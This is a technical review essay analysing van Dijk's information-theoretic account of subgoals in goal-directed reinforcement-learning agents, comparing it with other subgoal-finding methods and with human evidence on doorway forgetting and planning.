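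An agent that remembers its own actions could also avoid reading the goal again. If it takes the exit that matches its lane, it is right at the second fork exactly when it was right at the first, so it earns the same expected reward without new goal information. Van Dijk's model rules this out because the policy depends only on the present state and the goal. The apparent transition in version B is therefore partly a result of the agent's lack of memory.

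### Forks where most goals agree

Transitions can also disappear when the penalty for using goal information is high. Suppose three quarters of the goals require a left turn at a fork and one quarter require a right turn. An agent that always turns the correct way needs 0.81 bits of goal information there. But when βD is 1, the agent always goes left and uses no goal information.

To see why, start with an agent whose habit is to go left, except for a tiny probability r of going right. One round of the algorithm multiplies r by

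¾ exp(−βD) + ¼ exp(βD)

The first term comes from the goals that call for left and the second from those that call for right. The sum is below 1 whenever exp(βD) is between 1 and 3, so r shrinks towards 0. The agent starts to use its goal only when βD exceeds ln 3, or about 1.1. If a fraction f of the goals calls for the less common action, the threshold is ln((1−f)/f). It is about 2.2 when one goal in ten calls for that action and 0 when one in two does, so the agent needs some goal information at a balanced fork for any β above 0.

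The threshold matters for the rooms. Suppose the agent has just come through a doorway in the middle of the west wall of a seven-by-seven room, and its goal is equally likely to be any of the other 48 cells. East is a good first move for 42 of them. The other six are straight north or south along the wall, and going east first adds two steps to the route. With a reward of −1 per step and no later mistakes, moves to the north enter the agent's habit only if

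3 exp(2β) + 24 exp(−2β) + 21 > 48

which requires exp(2β) > 8, or β above 1.04. The same holds for moves to the south. Below that value, the agent always goes east from this cell and uses no goal information there.

In a room with a north and an east doorway, half the goals lie beyond each doorway, and a wrong turn at the crossing point again adds two steps. At β = 1, the agent needs 0.47 bits at the crossing point and 0 in the first cell beyond the doorway. A perfect agent needs 1 bit at the crossing point and at least 0.57 bits in that first cell. Transitions just beyond doorways are the safer result for a perfect agent, but they may be the first subgoals to disappear when an agent can tolerate mistakes. The agent still has to find its goal, so it may use the information further into the room instead.

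### One subgoal, two or none

With a fixed cut-off, gradual changes in these values can abruptly change the number of subgoals. Suppose a state counts as a subgoal if the agent needs at least 0.5 bits of new information there. In version A, let the correct lane be worth four units of reward and the correct exit one unit. At β = 0.5, the agent needs 0.47 bits at the first fork and 0.04 bits at the second, so neither counts. At β = 1, it needs 0.87 and 0.16 bits, so only the first counts. At β = 3, it needs 1.00 and 0.72 bits, so both count. The number of subgoals rises from zero to one at β = 0.52 and from one to two at β = 2.09, although the task stays the same.

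The number of subgoals still depends on β with a relative cut-off. If a subgoal is any state that needs at least half as much new information as the strongest transition, there is one at β = 1 and two at β = 3. Counting local peaks makes the number more stable in version A, because the agent uses no goal information in the corridor and both forks are peaks at any β above 0. In version B, however, the second fork then counts as a subgoal unless the agent never makes mistakes.

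The ranking of the forks is more stable than their number, but it can change too. Suppose that three quarters of the goals require the left lane, while the exits remain balanced and the rewards stay at four and one. At β = 1, the lane choice requires 0.68 bits of new information and the exit choice 0.16. At β = 3, the lane choice still requires more, 0.81 bits against 0.72, but at β = 4 the exit choice requires the most, at 0.87 bits. The size of the reward matters most at low β, where information is penalized heavily, while at high β the ranking depends on how evenly the goals are divided.

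The possible locations of subgoals are what change least. Lowering β, which penalizes information use more heavily, can't create a transition in a corridor with one sensible move, because the agent uses no goal information there at any β. But it can make the agent avoid a fork. Suppose the shortest route has a balanced fork where a wrong turn adds ten steps, and another route is one step longer but has no forks. The longer route is better on average once the agent would choose wrongly at the fork more than one time in ten, which happens when β falls below 0.22 per step of reward.

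At that point an agent at the fork would still need 0.53 bits, but agents no longer go there. The fork would show up on a map of the information needed in each state but would be blank on a map weighted by visits, like those in van Dijk's thesis.

### When information about the state is expensive

Van Dijk's claim that α makes no difference at optimal performance fails for some tasks with tied actions, as the earlier example of two rooms and two equally likely goals showed. Ties can also move the transition state. Suppose the agent now passes through both rooms in turn. In the second room, it must go right for goal 1 and left for goal 2, but in the first it can go either way for goal 1.

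If only goal information is penalized (α = 0), the agent goes left in the first room for both goals and needs 1 new bit in the second. If only state information is penalized (α = 1), it goes right in both rooms for goal 1 and left in both for goal 2, so its action never depends on the room. It uses 1 new bit in the first room and none in the second. With equal weights, it does best to go right in the first room half the time for goal 1, which takes 0.31 new bits in the first room and 0.69 in the second. The agent earns the same reward in all three cases, but the main transition moves from one room to the other.

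The same thing happens to crossing points. In the seven-by-seven room with a north and an east doorway, suppose an agent's goal is one of the two doorways. If the agent tries to use little information about its goal, it walks from the south-west corner to the centre before it uses its 1 bit.

Suppose only state information is heavily penalised, and all 49 cells have equal weight, as in the standard method. North is a good move towards the north doorway in 43 of the cells, so it becomes the agent's default move for that goal. Where north and east are equally good, the agent goes north 88% of the time when heading for the north doorway, and east 88% of the time when heading for the east doorway. The first step therefore gives an observer 0.48 bits of information about the goal. The agent still takes a shortest route of ten steps, but it passes through the centre in only about 2% of runs.

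Van Dijk's result may be right for the averages in his six-room world, which has many more goals, but averages can't show whether the information has moved from one cell to another. Unlike doorways, the crossing points depend on which information is hard for the agent to get. They are subgoals for an agent that has trouble consulting its goal, and there is much less reason to expect them if the agent can easily consult its goal but has trouble telling where it is.

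### The discount factor, the history and the mix of goals

The discount factor γ has no effect on a perfect agent in these grids, because a shortest route is best for any γ between 0 and 1. It matters once the agent makes mistakes. With the 2010 paper's reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a move that adds two steps to a route of n steps loses

D = γⁿ⁻¹ (1 − γ²)

With discounting, a mistake loses less reward the farther the agent is from its goal. With γ = 0.9 and β = 20, an agent that makes no later mistakes needs 0.85 bits at a balanced fork one step from its goal, 0.26 bits at eleven steps and 0.04 bits at twenty-one. The map would therefore show strong transitions near the goals and weak ones at crossing points far from them. With the thesis's reward of −1 per step and no discounting, the same mistake loses 2 units of reward at any distance.

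These two reward schemes give the same optimal policies, but they can produce quite different subgoals when the agent performs less than optimally. A very low discount factor can even distort a calculation meant to describe a perfect agent. With γ = 0.5, a two-step mistake thirty steps from the goal reduces the reward by about 1.4 billionths of a unit, so even with β set to a million, the agent would use almost no goal information there.

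The length of the history, by contrast, matters even for perfect play. In version B, if the corridor is longer than the history the researcher includes, that history no longer contains the choice of lane, and the second fork goes from 0 new bits to 1. With the 2010 paper's five-step limit, adding a few cells to a corridor could turn one subgoal into two.

When an agent makes mistakes, a longer history also gives better evidence of its goal, because the mistakes average out. Suppose version B has a third fork that depends on x again. At βD = 3, the new information at the three forks is 0.725, 0.162 and 0.074 bits. At βD = 1, it is 0.160, 0.127 and 0.105 bits, because the agent's past choices reveal x much more slowly. If the history included only the latest choice, the new information at the third fork would be the same as at the second. The more heavily information is penalized, the more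 past choices a researcher has to include before a repeated use of the goal no longer registers as new information.

Changing the mix of goals has a small effect on a perfect agent's goal information but can have a large effect on that of other agents. If the proportions at a fork shift from 50–50 to 70–30, a perfect agent's goal information falls from 1 bit to 0.88. For an agent with βD = 1, it falls from 0.16 bits to 0.04, and it reaches 0 at about 73–27. A researcher who has estimated the mix from a few dozen observed errands could easily be wrong by that much. A transition that barely exceeds the cut-off for an economical agent should therefore be checked against other plausible mixes.

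### Counting future information

So far the agent has minimised the information it uses at each step, without considering how its present action affects the information it will need later. *Look-Ahead Relevant Information* (Van Dijk and Polani, 2011) takes this later need into account for an agent with a single task that has to use information about its state. Van Dijk's thesis gives the example of a driver crossing a city. Driving straight into the centre is easy at first but leads to many difficult junctions. To reach the ring road, the driver must get through a complicated roundabout, but then has little to think about. A driver who considers only the next decision goes straight ahead, while one who also considers later decisions may take the roundabout.

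The thesis defines the look-ahead information F of a state as the information the agent uses there plus the discounted amount it expects to use afterwards:

F(s) = Σ π(a|s) log [ π(a|s) / p(a) ] + γ Σ P(s′|s) F(s′)

The first sum is over actions and the second over the states that may follow under the policy. The habit p(a) is the agent's average behaviour over all states, because this version measures information about the state. The 2011 paper used H(A) − H(A|s) for the current step instead. Van Dijk replaced that term because it can be negative in states where the agent is unusually uncertain what to do. Those states would then seem to cancel information the agent had already processed.

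The new policy formula subtracts the future information that each action leads to:

π(a|s) = p(a) exp( β U(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) F(s′) ) / Z(s)

As β grows, the utilities dominate, and the future information only affects the choice between actions that earn the same reward. This can still change the route. In one example from the thesis, two equally long paths lead to the goal. On the first, the agent has to alternate between two actions, and on the second, either action works at every step. With the single-step method, started from a random policy, the agent uses both paths and needs an average of ⅓ bit per step. With look-ahead, it repeats one action along the second path and needs 0 bits.

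Van Dijk and Polani tested the method on a grid of 40 by 17 cells, where an agent has to cross water from west to east. It can jump east, north-east or south-east. The northern land path is dry all the way, the southern one ends in a strip of water, and two paths between them consist of lily pads. The agent normally loses 1 point per jump, but it loses 10 if it lands in the water. Half of all jumps from a lily pad land one cell too far north or south, so an agent on the pads has to watch its position closely.

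Three of the four paths allow the best possible reward. In the northern part of the world, the single-step agent was equally likely to take the land path or the lily pads beside it. The look-ahead agent took the land path whenever it could. For the same reward, it needed 0.78 bits per step, 25% less than the single-step agent. But it needed more information during the first five steps, when it had to steer towards the right path.

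The advantage shrank as the agent accepted lower performance. The best expected utility was −19. At −22.8 the saving had fallen to about 10%, and at −25 it was gone. For the lowest values of β, the look-ahead agent needed slightly more information than the single-step agent for the same performance. Van Dijk and Polani suggest that the algorithm may have found only local minima, or that their measure is an incomplete estimate of an action's later effects. In the thesis, van Dijk adds that a low discount factor also weakens the effect, because the agent gives less weight to future savings.

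This experiment also revealed a problem with the original procedure, which gives every state the same weight. At low β, it produced policies that weren't local minima, and the agent sometimes performed worse with more information. Recomputing the weights from the policy in each round removed this drop in performance. The standard method for goal information also uses equal weights, so a researcher who maps transitions at low β should first check that any change comes from the task and not from the algorithm.

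An agent that looks ahead can change its environment as well as its route, removing some of the places where it would otherwise have to make a decision. In another of van Dijk's experiments, an agent circles a track with three lanes and six obstacles, which it can walk around or push over with no extra penalty. After each round, a fallen obstacle has a 10% chance of standing up again. The agent that minimised information one step at a time avoided the obstacles and needed 0.45 bits per step. The agent that looked ahead kept one lane clear and walked straight along it, which required only 0.13 bits per step.

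An agent may also have a reason to remember its own choices. Van Dijk gave an agent a small memory in a task with two equally good routes, each with a regular pattern of actions. The single-step method left the memory unused, because storing something has an immediate cost and only a later benefit. When the method looked ahead, the agent's average sensory information fell from 0.875 bits to 0.7 with two possible memory contents and to 0.23 with four. If a similar agent remembered its lane in version B of the two-lane example, it could take the matching exit, and the apparent transition at the second fork would disappear.

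Van Dijk's analysis of goals uses the single-step method. Extending look-ahead to goal information could move the transitions, because the agent would avoid routes where it must consult its goal repeatedly. For example, a north hall might have three forks in a row, with lanes that merge after each fork, and the correct lane might always depend on the same bit x. A south hall of equal length has one such fork. A perfect agent needs 1 bit of new information in either hall, but it uses 3 bits in total in the north hall and 1 in the south. With look-ahead it always goes south, so its only transition is at the southern fork.

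The crossing point would become a less stable subgoal if the information in each cell were calculated from the goals of the agents that actually get there. In the room with two doorways, the agent can choose its doorway at the start and walk along the wall, or wait until the centre to choose. Both plans would use 1 bit in total, because an agent that chose early doesn't need the bit again when everyone on its side of the room is going to the same doorway. Without discounting, an agent that looks ahead has no reason to prefer the centre. With γ = 0.9, a bit used after six steps counts as 0.53 bits, so the agent waits.

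A single doorway between two rooms doesn't allow this exchange. All routes to goals on the other side merge there, so the agent's position no longer shows which goal it has. If the agent chose its route to the doorway based on the exact goal, it would have to use the same information again on the other side.

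## Comparison with other ways of finding subgoals

Van Dijk's maps don't show which states other methods would pick, so this comparison starts from the rules each method uses. The transition rule picks states where the amount of new goal information, discarded goal information or both is markedly high. Other rules are based on the layout alone, on one particular goal, or on how hard it is for the agent to keep track of its position. The examples and figures below are new calculations unless a source is named.

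### States on many shortest routes

Many early methods looked for bottlenecks. Some of them divide the transition graph into blocks, with many links inside each block and few between blocks, and treat the states that join two blocks as subgoals. This works for doorways. It fails in a grid where one long-range action links two distant cells, according to Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*. They argue that a doorway is useful because it lies between many starts and destinations, and they measure this directly:

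betweenness of v = Σ w(s,t) σ(s,t,v) / σ(s,t)

The sum runs over all pairs of a start s and a destination t other than v. Here σ(s,t) is the number of shortest paths from s to t, σ(s,t,v) is the number of those that pass through v, and w(s,t) is a weight for the pair. A subgoal is a state with a higher score than its immediate neighbours. In a grid of two rooms, the subgoals are the two cells on either side of the doorway, which score slightly higher than the doorway.

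To compare this with the transition rule, take the seven-by-seven room with a north and an east doorway, with one goal beyond each doorway and an agent that may start in any of the 49 cells. The centre scores 19.0, the next cell to the north 21.7, the cell just inside the north doorway 49.2, and the doorway 49. The scores rise from the centre to the cell just inside the doorway, so the centre is not a subgoal. Yet an agent that comes from the south-west and uses as little goal information as possible needs 1 new bit of information about the goal at the centre.

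A cell in open space can also have high betweenness because it lies between opposite sides of a room. In an empty room of three by three cells, the centre scores highest at 10.7, and the middle cell along each wall scores 5.0, counting each pair of cells once. In the room with two doorways, the traffic towards the doorways outweighs this effect.

With equal weights, betweenness also doesn't depend on how likely each goal is. Şimşek and Barto included the weights partly to correct this, and suggest basing them on a probability distribution over reward functions. For tic-tac-toe, they gave a weight of 1 to paths that end in a win for the agent and 0 to all others. The highest-scoring state let the agent set up a fork, a position with two ways to win on the next turn.

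Even with the right weights, the two rules can disagree. In the two-lane example, if only routes from the first fork to an exit have weight, the corridor states and the second fork tie for the highest score because all of these routes pass through them. Şimşek and Barto count ties as peaks, so their rule makes all of these states subgoals in both versions. The new goal information at the second fork, however, is 1 bit in version A and 0 in version B. No choice of weights can reproduce this difference, because a weight depends only on where a route starts and ends, and the two versions differ in how the choice of lane relates to the choice of exit.

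There is better evidence that subgoals chosen by betweenness help an agent learn. Şimşek and Barto gave an agent 100 tasks in the two-room grid, each with a random goal cell. The agent learned much faster with skills for reaching the betweenness peaks than with single moves alone. Skills for reaching randomly chosen states helped much less.

Computing betweenness exactly, however, is no easier than solving for every goal. The time it takes grows with the number of states times the number of links. For the grid of 680 cells, this product is as large as the complete table of utilities that the transition rule requires. Şimşek and Barto therefore also propose an approximation, in which the agent builds small graphs from short stretches of its experience, finds the peaks in each, and accepts a state as a subgoal if it is a peak often enough. This approximation finds subgoals without first solving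 the whole task, which the transition rule cannot yet do.

### States that are hard to avoid

A state can also matter because the agent can't reach one particular goal without it. Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots*, use this idea to choose which steps a robot should mention when it explains a plan. They calculate the importance of a state on the robot's route as follows:

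1. Put a simulated robot in the state and have it take a fixed number of random actions, without allowing it the best action there.
2. Let it follow its usual policy to the goal, and note whether it passes through the original state again.
3. Repeat this many times. The importance is the fraction of trials in which it returns.

A subgoal is a step on the route where the importance drops below a threshold. Sakai and colleagues set the threshold at the average importance.

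In the key example, this rule can find the subgoal that the transition rule misses. An agent at the hook without the key has to come back for it if it leaves, so the importance is 1. Once the agent has the key, it can usually reach the locked door by several routes, so the importance falls. If it falls past the threshold, taking the key is a subgoal.

The rule also works for an agent with a single goal, for which the transition rule finds no subgoals. But it can't identify a place where agents with different goals start to take different paths, because it is applied to only one goal at a time.

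If the threshold is the average importance along a route, whether a state counts as a subgoal depends on the other states in the route. Suppose a route has ten states, a doorway with an importance of 0.6 and nine others with 0.2. The average is 0.24, so the doorway is a subgoal. If the route also includes a corridor of ten cells, each with an importance of 1, the average rises to 0.62 and the doorway no longer qualifies, even though its own importance is still 0.6.

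Song (2024), in *Probabilistic World Modeling with Asymmetric Distance Measure*, also looks for states that only a few paths lead through, but as seen from a chosen reference state, such as the agent's present position. The method learns from recorded sequences of states how likely one state is to follow another within C steps:

reachability from u to w ≈ (1/C) Σ P(w after t steps from u)

where the sum runs over t from 1 to C. A neural network turns these probabilities into distances, and the subgoals lie in regions where the resulting map has few points. Because the probabilities can differ in the two directions, so can the subgoals. Song's example is a theme park that requires a ticket to enter but not to leave, so the entrance is a subgoal only for someone arriving.

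As in Song's method, the crossing point in the seven-by-seven room depends on where the agent comes from. The direction matters there because the agent's goals diverge, whereas in Song's method it matters because of what is possible in the world. A ticket gate that every visitor has to go through is a subgoal by Song's rule, even though nobody needs new goal information there.

### Decision states

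InfoBot (Goyal et al., 2019) is the closest alternative to the transition rule and uses nearly the same mathematics. It identifies decision states, where the agent's action depends strongly on its goal. These states have a high I(G;A|s), the amount of goal information that the agent needs in state s. New goal information is this amount minus the part already predictable from the agent's history.

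Every state with high new goal information is therefore a decision state, but some decision states require no new goal information. At the second fork in version B, for example, the agent needs 1 bit that it has already used to choose its lane. If ten forks in a row all depend on x, all ten are decision states, but only the first has high new goal information. Ending an option at every decision state would make the agent consult its goal ten times when once is enough.

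A state can also be a transition state without being a decision state. In the corridor between the two forks, the discarded goal information is 1 bit, so every state there is a transition state by the thesis's definition. None of them is a decision state, because the agent makes the same move whatever its goal.

Decision states are more practical to find because they don't require a record of the agent's past. They may also describe a forgetful agent better, since I(G;A|s) includes information that the agent has used before and must load again. For an agent with a reliable memory, new goal information gives a better division into subtasks.

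### Stop-overs that make a route cheaper

In all the rules so far, the world or the goal determines the subgoals. An agent may also choose a stop-over because it makes the route easier to follow, as a hiker in fog may aim for a fence and then walk along it to a hut. *A space of goals* works this out for an agent that has to pay for information about its own position. For each goal, the paper defines the information that the agent uses on the rest of its route:

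D(s) = average of { log [ π(a|s) / p(a) ] + D(s′) }

Here p(a) is the agent's habit on the way to this goal, averaged over the states it visits from all possible starts. An agent that does the same thing everywhere uses no information. The total cost, called the free energy, combines this information with the length of the route:

F(s) = D(s) / β + expected number of steps

One unit of information is penalized as much as a hundredth of a step when β = 100, and as much as 100 steps when β = 0.01.

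On an ordinary map, a stop-over can never make the shortest route shorter. At best it lies on that route and adds nothing, so the two parts add up exactly to the whole. An infodesic is a route with this property when free energy replaces distance:

F(start to goal) = F(start to stop-over) + F(stop-over to goal)

Exact infodesics may have no stop-overs, so the paper also allows sequences where the two sides differ by less than a small fraction ε.

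Unlike distance, the free energy of a route can fall when the agent splits the route at a subgoal along the way, because it can use a different habit for each part. In an L-shaped corridor of eleven cells, an agent walks five steps north to the bend and five steps east to the goal. If one agent starts in each cell, 15 of their 55 moves towards the goal are north and 40 are east. An agent that never makes a mistake uses 1.87 bits for each move north and 0.46 for each move east, or 11.7 bits for the whole walk. Agents heading for the bend come from both arms, so half of their moves are north and half are west. An agent that makes the bend its first goal therefore uses 5 bits to reach it and 2.3 for the rest of the walk. The total is 7.3 bits, which is 4.4 fewer for the same ten steps.

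*A space of goals* reports its largest effect in a seven-by-seven grid where the agent can move in eight directions. The agent starts in a corner, and its goal is the next cell along the wall. With β = 0.01, the free energy penalizes using different actions in different places so heavily that the agent does nearly the same thing everywhere. In the corner, it usually walks into a wall, and it makes the correct move only about 1.6% of the time. The direct route has a free energy of 73.9, mostly because the agent needs around 60 attempts to get out of the corner. If it first heads for the cell diagonally inside the corner and then for the goal, the free energy is 10.92, about 85% less.

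The paper prints this result with the wrong sign. Its formula subtracts the cost with the stop-over from the direct cost and divides by the direct cost, which gives (73.9 − 10.92) / 73.9 = +0.85, but the printed result is −0.85. The negative number would be right if the subtraction went the other way round, as it does in the paper's definition of an approximate infodesic. The journal version of *A space of goals* repeats the slip. Two other examples, at β = 0.07, have the same mismatch, since their formulas would make the stop-over more expensive while the text describes it as cheaper. With the signs read consistently, the examples are:

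| β | Start | Goal | Stop-over | Change in free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Corner | Another corner on the same side | Cell diagonally inside the goal corner | −0.05% |
| 0.07 | Near the middle of the far wall | Cell diagonally next to the centre | Corner nearest the goal | −18.7% |
| 0.07 | Corner | Cell diagonally next to the centre | Corner nearest the goal, then the cell diagonally inside it | −19.7% |
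| 0.01 | Corner | Next cell along the wall | Cell diagonally inside the corner | −85% |

The stop-overs differ, but so do the starts and goals, so the table doesn't show how a stop-over moves when only β changes. At β = 0.07, a search over all three-state sequences also found that corners were the most common stop-overs. Corners are easy to reach because walls stop an agent that goes too far, and the agent loses only a step when it bumps into one. According to the paper, a large penalty for hitting walls would make the agent avoid corners, so these subgoals depend on the penalties for both mistakes and information.

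That search accepted only sequences where the costs differed by less than 5%. The first stop-over in the table meets this standard, but the other three reduce the cost too much. The infodesic rule is therefore good at finding places the agent can visit on the way at almost no extra cost, but excludes the stop-overs that help most. Searching for the largest reduction in free energy would find those instead.

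Some of the reduction may also arise because the calculation leaves out the information an agent with two policies needs to know which one it is following. The paper suggests counting this information at every decision for a memoryless agent. In the L-shaped corridor, this would add 1 bit for each of the ten steps, raising the total from 7.3 to 17.3 bits, more than the 11.7 bits of the direct plan. If the agent could remember which part of the route it was on and needed the extra bit only at the bend, the total with the stop-over would be 8.3 bits, still less than the direct plan.

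The bend is not a transition state if the end of the corridor is the only goal, since the agent never needs to consult its goal. The calculation in *A space of goals* allows the agent a separate policy for each goal without penalty, so a fork does not count as a subgoal just because the routes to different goals separate there. One approach measures the information an agent needs about its goal, and the other measures the information it needs about its position. An agent that has trouble with both might have both kinds of subgoal.

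### Grouping goals and experiences

One can also divide a task by sorting its goals into groups, as van Dijk did when he compressed the goal into a few labels. His method chooses the probability p(z|g) of each label z for each goal g so as to

minimise I(G;Z) − β I(Z;A|S)

The labels should contain little information about the goal overall but as much as possible of what the agent needs to choose its actions. The derivation is like the one for the policy, and it gives

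p(z|g) = p(z) exp( −β Σ p(s) KL(s,g,z) ) / N(g)

N(g) makes the probabilities add up to 1. KL(s,g,z) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the agent does in state s for goal g and what it does there on average for all goals with label z, so goals that require similar behaviour share a label. The formula printed in the thesis lacks the factor −β. Without it, each goal would tend to get the label whose behaviour fits it worst.

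In the rooms, goals behind the same doorway require the same moves from everywhere outside, so they usually end up in the same group. But the most even division doesn't always have one label per room. In van Dijk's asymmetric layout, for example, seven labels did better than six.

For example, suppose a building has five rooms of 40 cells and one of 80. With one label per room, the labels carry 2.52 bits out of a possible 2.58, a ratio of 0.976. Adding a seventh label to split the large room in half makes all the groups equal and raises the ratio to 1. But the new border runs across open floor, where agents can cross at many points, so their routes don't have to meet. Dividing the goals evenly is therefore different from finding where an agent has to consult its goal, even though both often pick out doorways.

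In version B of the two-lane example, two labels are enough, one for each value of x. In version A, the agent needs four labels to act correctly at both forks, because two labels can encode either x or y but not both. The ratio is 1 with either two or four labels, so it doesn't show that two are too few. Hyeon and colleagues' 2026 test would show this, because it requires that once the agent has the label, knowing the full goal doesn't further help it choose an action.

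In another experiment, Van Dijk chose labels that made the agent's position as informative as possible about its action, keeping I(S;A|Z) high instead of I(Z;A|S). In the nine-room world, the groups then extended through walls into neighbouring rooms and were arranged around the centre of the building, roughly by compass direction. He compares this to taking the stairs, where knowing the current floor is useful only if one also knows which floor to reach. Saving goal information therefore doesn't by itself produce groups that match rooms, because the groups also depend on what the remaining information is used for. Van Dijk expects agents with different actions to form different groups as well.

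More recent work lets the goal determine what counts as a state, whereas in most models, including van Dijk's, the states are given first and the goals are defined over them. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) defines a goal as a preference among probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. All distributions that are equally good for the goal form one "telic state". For someone who only wants to reach the park, all routes there form one group. If the person also wants coffee on the way, routes that pass the café form a separate group.

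This theory groups experiences that are equivalent for one goal, whereas van Dijk's labels group goals that call for similar behaviour. It also doesn't determine where along a route the goal matters. In version A of the two-lane example, each run can be treated as a single experience, as Amir and colleagues treat the routes to the park. If the correct lane and the correct exit earn the same reward, the four possible runs form three groups, because a run with only the correct lane is as good as one with only the correct exit. If the lane earns more than the exit, they form four groups. In both cases, the new goal information for an agent that always chooses correctly is 1 bit at each fork.

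## Evidence from human memory and planning

At the end of his chapter on goals, van Dijk suggests that the high discarded goal information he found around doorways could be related to evidence that people forget things when they walk through a door. He cites *Walking through doorways causes forgetting* (Radvansky, Krawietz and Tamplin, 2011), one of a series of experiments on this "doorway effect". Van Dijk's maps come from a model, so they can't show whether people load or unload information about their goals at doorways.

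### Forgetting at doorways

The basic design comes from an earlier paper with the same main title, *Walking Through Doorways Causes Forgetting* (Radvansky and Copeland, 2006). Participants played a computer game in which they put down one object at each table, picked up another, and carried it to the next table, which was either in the same room or through a door. Halfway there, a description such as "red cube" appeared on the screen, and participants had to say whether they recognised it.

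After going through a door, participants more often failed to recognise the object they were carrying. They had more trouble remembering objects they had already put down, but the doorway affected their memory of the carried object more.

Radvansky and colleagues repeated the test on smaller screens and in a real environment. In their last experiment, participants walked through several doorways back to the room where they had started (University of Notre Dame, *Walking through doorways causes forgetting new research shows*, 2011). Returning didn't improve their memory, so the effect isn't simply that people remember things best in the room where they learned them.

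In *Doorways do not always cause forgetting*, McFadyen, Nolan and colleagues (2021) estimated the effect in comparable earlier studies at d = 0.66, an average difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation. They then looked for it in their own four experiments.

In the first experiment, 29 people did a similar task in virtual reality. The rooms were identical, so only the door marked a change. Participants recognised about 95% of the objects whether or not they had gone through a door. Because this was close to a perfect score, McFadyen and colleagues had 45 other people count backwards during the task. Recognition fell to about 82%, and doorways again made almost no difference. But participants made more false alarms after a doorway. When a description combined the colour of one object with the shape of the other, they wrongly accepted it 38% of the time, compared with 30% without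 a doorway. They seemed to mix up the objects more than they forgot them.

In the other two experiments, each with 26 people, participants memorised the positions of 16 butterfly photographs and then either watched a video of a walk along a hallway or walked along it themselves. In half of the trials, curtains divided the hallway. The curtains changed average accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

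These results weaken the case for a general doorway effect, but the first experiment could easily have missed a small one. McFadyen and colleagues calculated that they needed 27 participants to detect an effect of 0.66. They also cite a finding that the effect is about half as large when people don't control their own movement, as was the case in the virtual rooms they used. Detecting an effect of 0.33 with the same reliability would take roughly 100 participants. But they also point out that the differences in some earlier studies amount to only one or two trials per person.

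Later studies have had mixed results. According to *The effect of spatial boundaries on memory in a virtual environment*, one group found a doorway effect on memory for images in immersive virtual reality, while another found that doorways had little additional effect on memory for word lists.

### Objects are not goals

Even a reliable doorway effect would be weak evidence for van Dijk's model, because these experiments test memory for objects. A participant would carry a red cube to the same table as a blue cone, so the object's colour and shape are not goal information that guides the walk. Since there is only one place to go next, participants need no new goal information at the door and have none to discard.

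If the model were extended to anything a person has to keep in mind for a task, it would seem to make the wrong prediction. An agent that uses memory sparingly discards information it no longer needs, so walking through a doorway should mainly affect memory for the object the person has put down. Radvansky and Copeland found a larger effect for the object the person was carrying. Participants did remember the put-down object less well overall, which fits the idea that people discard information they no longer need, but they would have started discarding it at the table, not at the door.

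Psychologists usually explain the effect by the way people divide their experience into events. When one event ends, its details are less likely to be useful in the next, so people clear them from working memory. McFadyen and colleagues note a difficulty with this explanation too, because participants in these experiments still need to remember the objects after going through the door.

*Episodes, events, and models* proposes that people divide events by location when their high-level goal stays the same or they have none. If that is right, walking through a doorway can affect memory even when the goal information a person needs does not change.

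A closer test would give people a destination with two parts, such as "the west door, then the third shelf", and ask them to recall both after they had gone through the door. If people drop goal information once they have used it, they should forget the door more often than the shelf. The routes from the two doors would have to merge before the question, so that people couldn't infer which door they had used from where they were standing.

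### Where people place subgoals

Experiments on planning come closer to van Dijk's question, because researchers ask people to choose subgoals. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) cite van Dijk and Polani's definition but propose a different standard, that the best set of subtasks is the one that makes it easiest to discover good behaviour across many tasks.

The score of a set of subtasks is the probability that an agent that fills in all its policies at random will produce the right route for every task. Suppose two tasks share a stretch of five choices, each between two actions. An agent without subtasks has to guess the stretch twice, and succeeds one time in 1,024. An agent with a subtask for the stretch guesses the five choices only once, but has to pick the subtask from three possibilities at the start of each task, so it succeeds one time in 288.

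Subtasks that ended at doorways scored highest in a simulated grid of four rooms and helped an agent learn much faster. An agent with subtasks for reaching corners learned more slowly than one with no subtasks. Van Dijk and colleagues' 2010 map had large transitions at corners as well as doorways, so the corner result is a further reason not to treat every transition on that map as a useful subgoal.

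Solway and colleagues then tested people in four experiments:

- Forty participants learned which places in a town of ten locations were next to each other, without ever seeing a map. They then chose a site for a bus stop that they could ride to from anywhere. After an adjustment for chance, their first choice was one of the two bottleneck locations 4.4 times as often as one of the others.
- Ten participants made deliveries in another town. When asked to name places on the shortest route between two points, they tended to name the bottleneck first.
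- Twenty-one participants judged whether a given place was on the shortest route. They answered correctly faster when that place was the bottleneck.
- Thirty-five participants solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves disks between pegs. When two solutions were equally short, 17 people mostly chose the one that crossed fewer boundaries between regions of the puzzle, and 7 mostly chose the other.

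These results are good evidence that people use bottlenecks in planning, but none of the experiments tests new goal information. A bottleneck is not always where an agent needs the most new information about its goal. In the first town, each location has three neighbours, and a single link joins two groups of five locations. A new calculation from van Dijk's definitions assumes that an agent takes shortest routes with as little goal information as possible, and that every pair of start and destination is equally likely. After the first decision of each trip, the agent needs an average of 0.40 bits of new information at each end of the link, and 0.50 bits at each of the four locations next to those ends.

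Applied strictly, the transition rule would therefore favour the neighbouring locations over the bottleneck. Multiplying by the number of visits puts the bottleneck well ahead. But a question about bus stops prompts people to think about how many routes pass through a place, so their answers can't show where they consult their goals.

Solway and colleagues found something like van Dijk's crossing points. In the four-room grid, their method sometimes picked out a single cell near the middle of a room, which they noted agreed with the work on goal information. They attributed the result to arbitrary choices among equally short routes, which happened to send many routes through the same few cells. They then selected a set of routes that avoided this crowding, because they thought the effect was unlikely to show up in averages over many people.

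That would be reasonable if each person broke ties in their own way. But if people save goal information, many of them should break ties in the same way and pass through the same cells. Choosing the routes in advance doesn't test whether they do, which is the question that matters for crossing points.

### A larger comparison of planning accounts

Graphs with an obvious bottleneck also make it hard to tell the existing accounts apart. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* (Tomov, Yagati and colleagues, 2020) assumes that people infer clusters of closely connected places. Its model reproduces the result of Solway and colleagues' second experiment, although it starts from a different idea than theirs.

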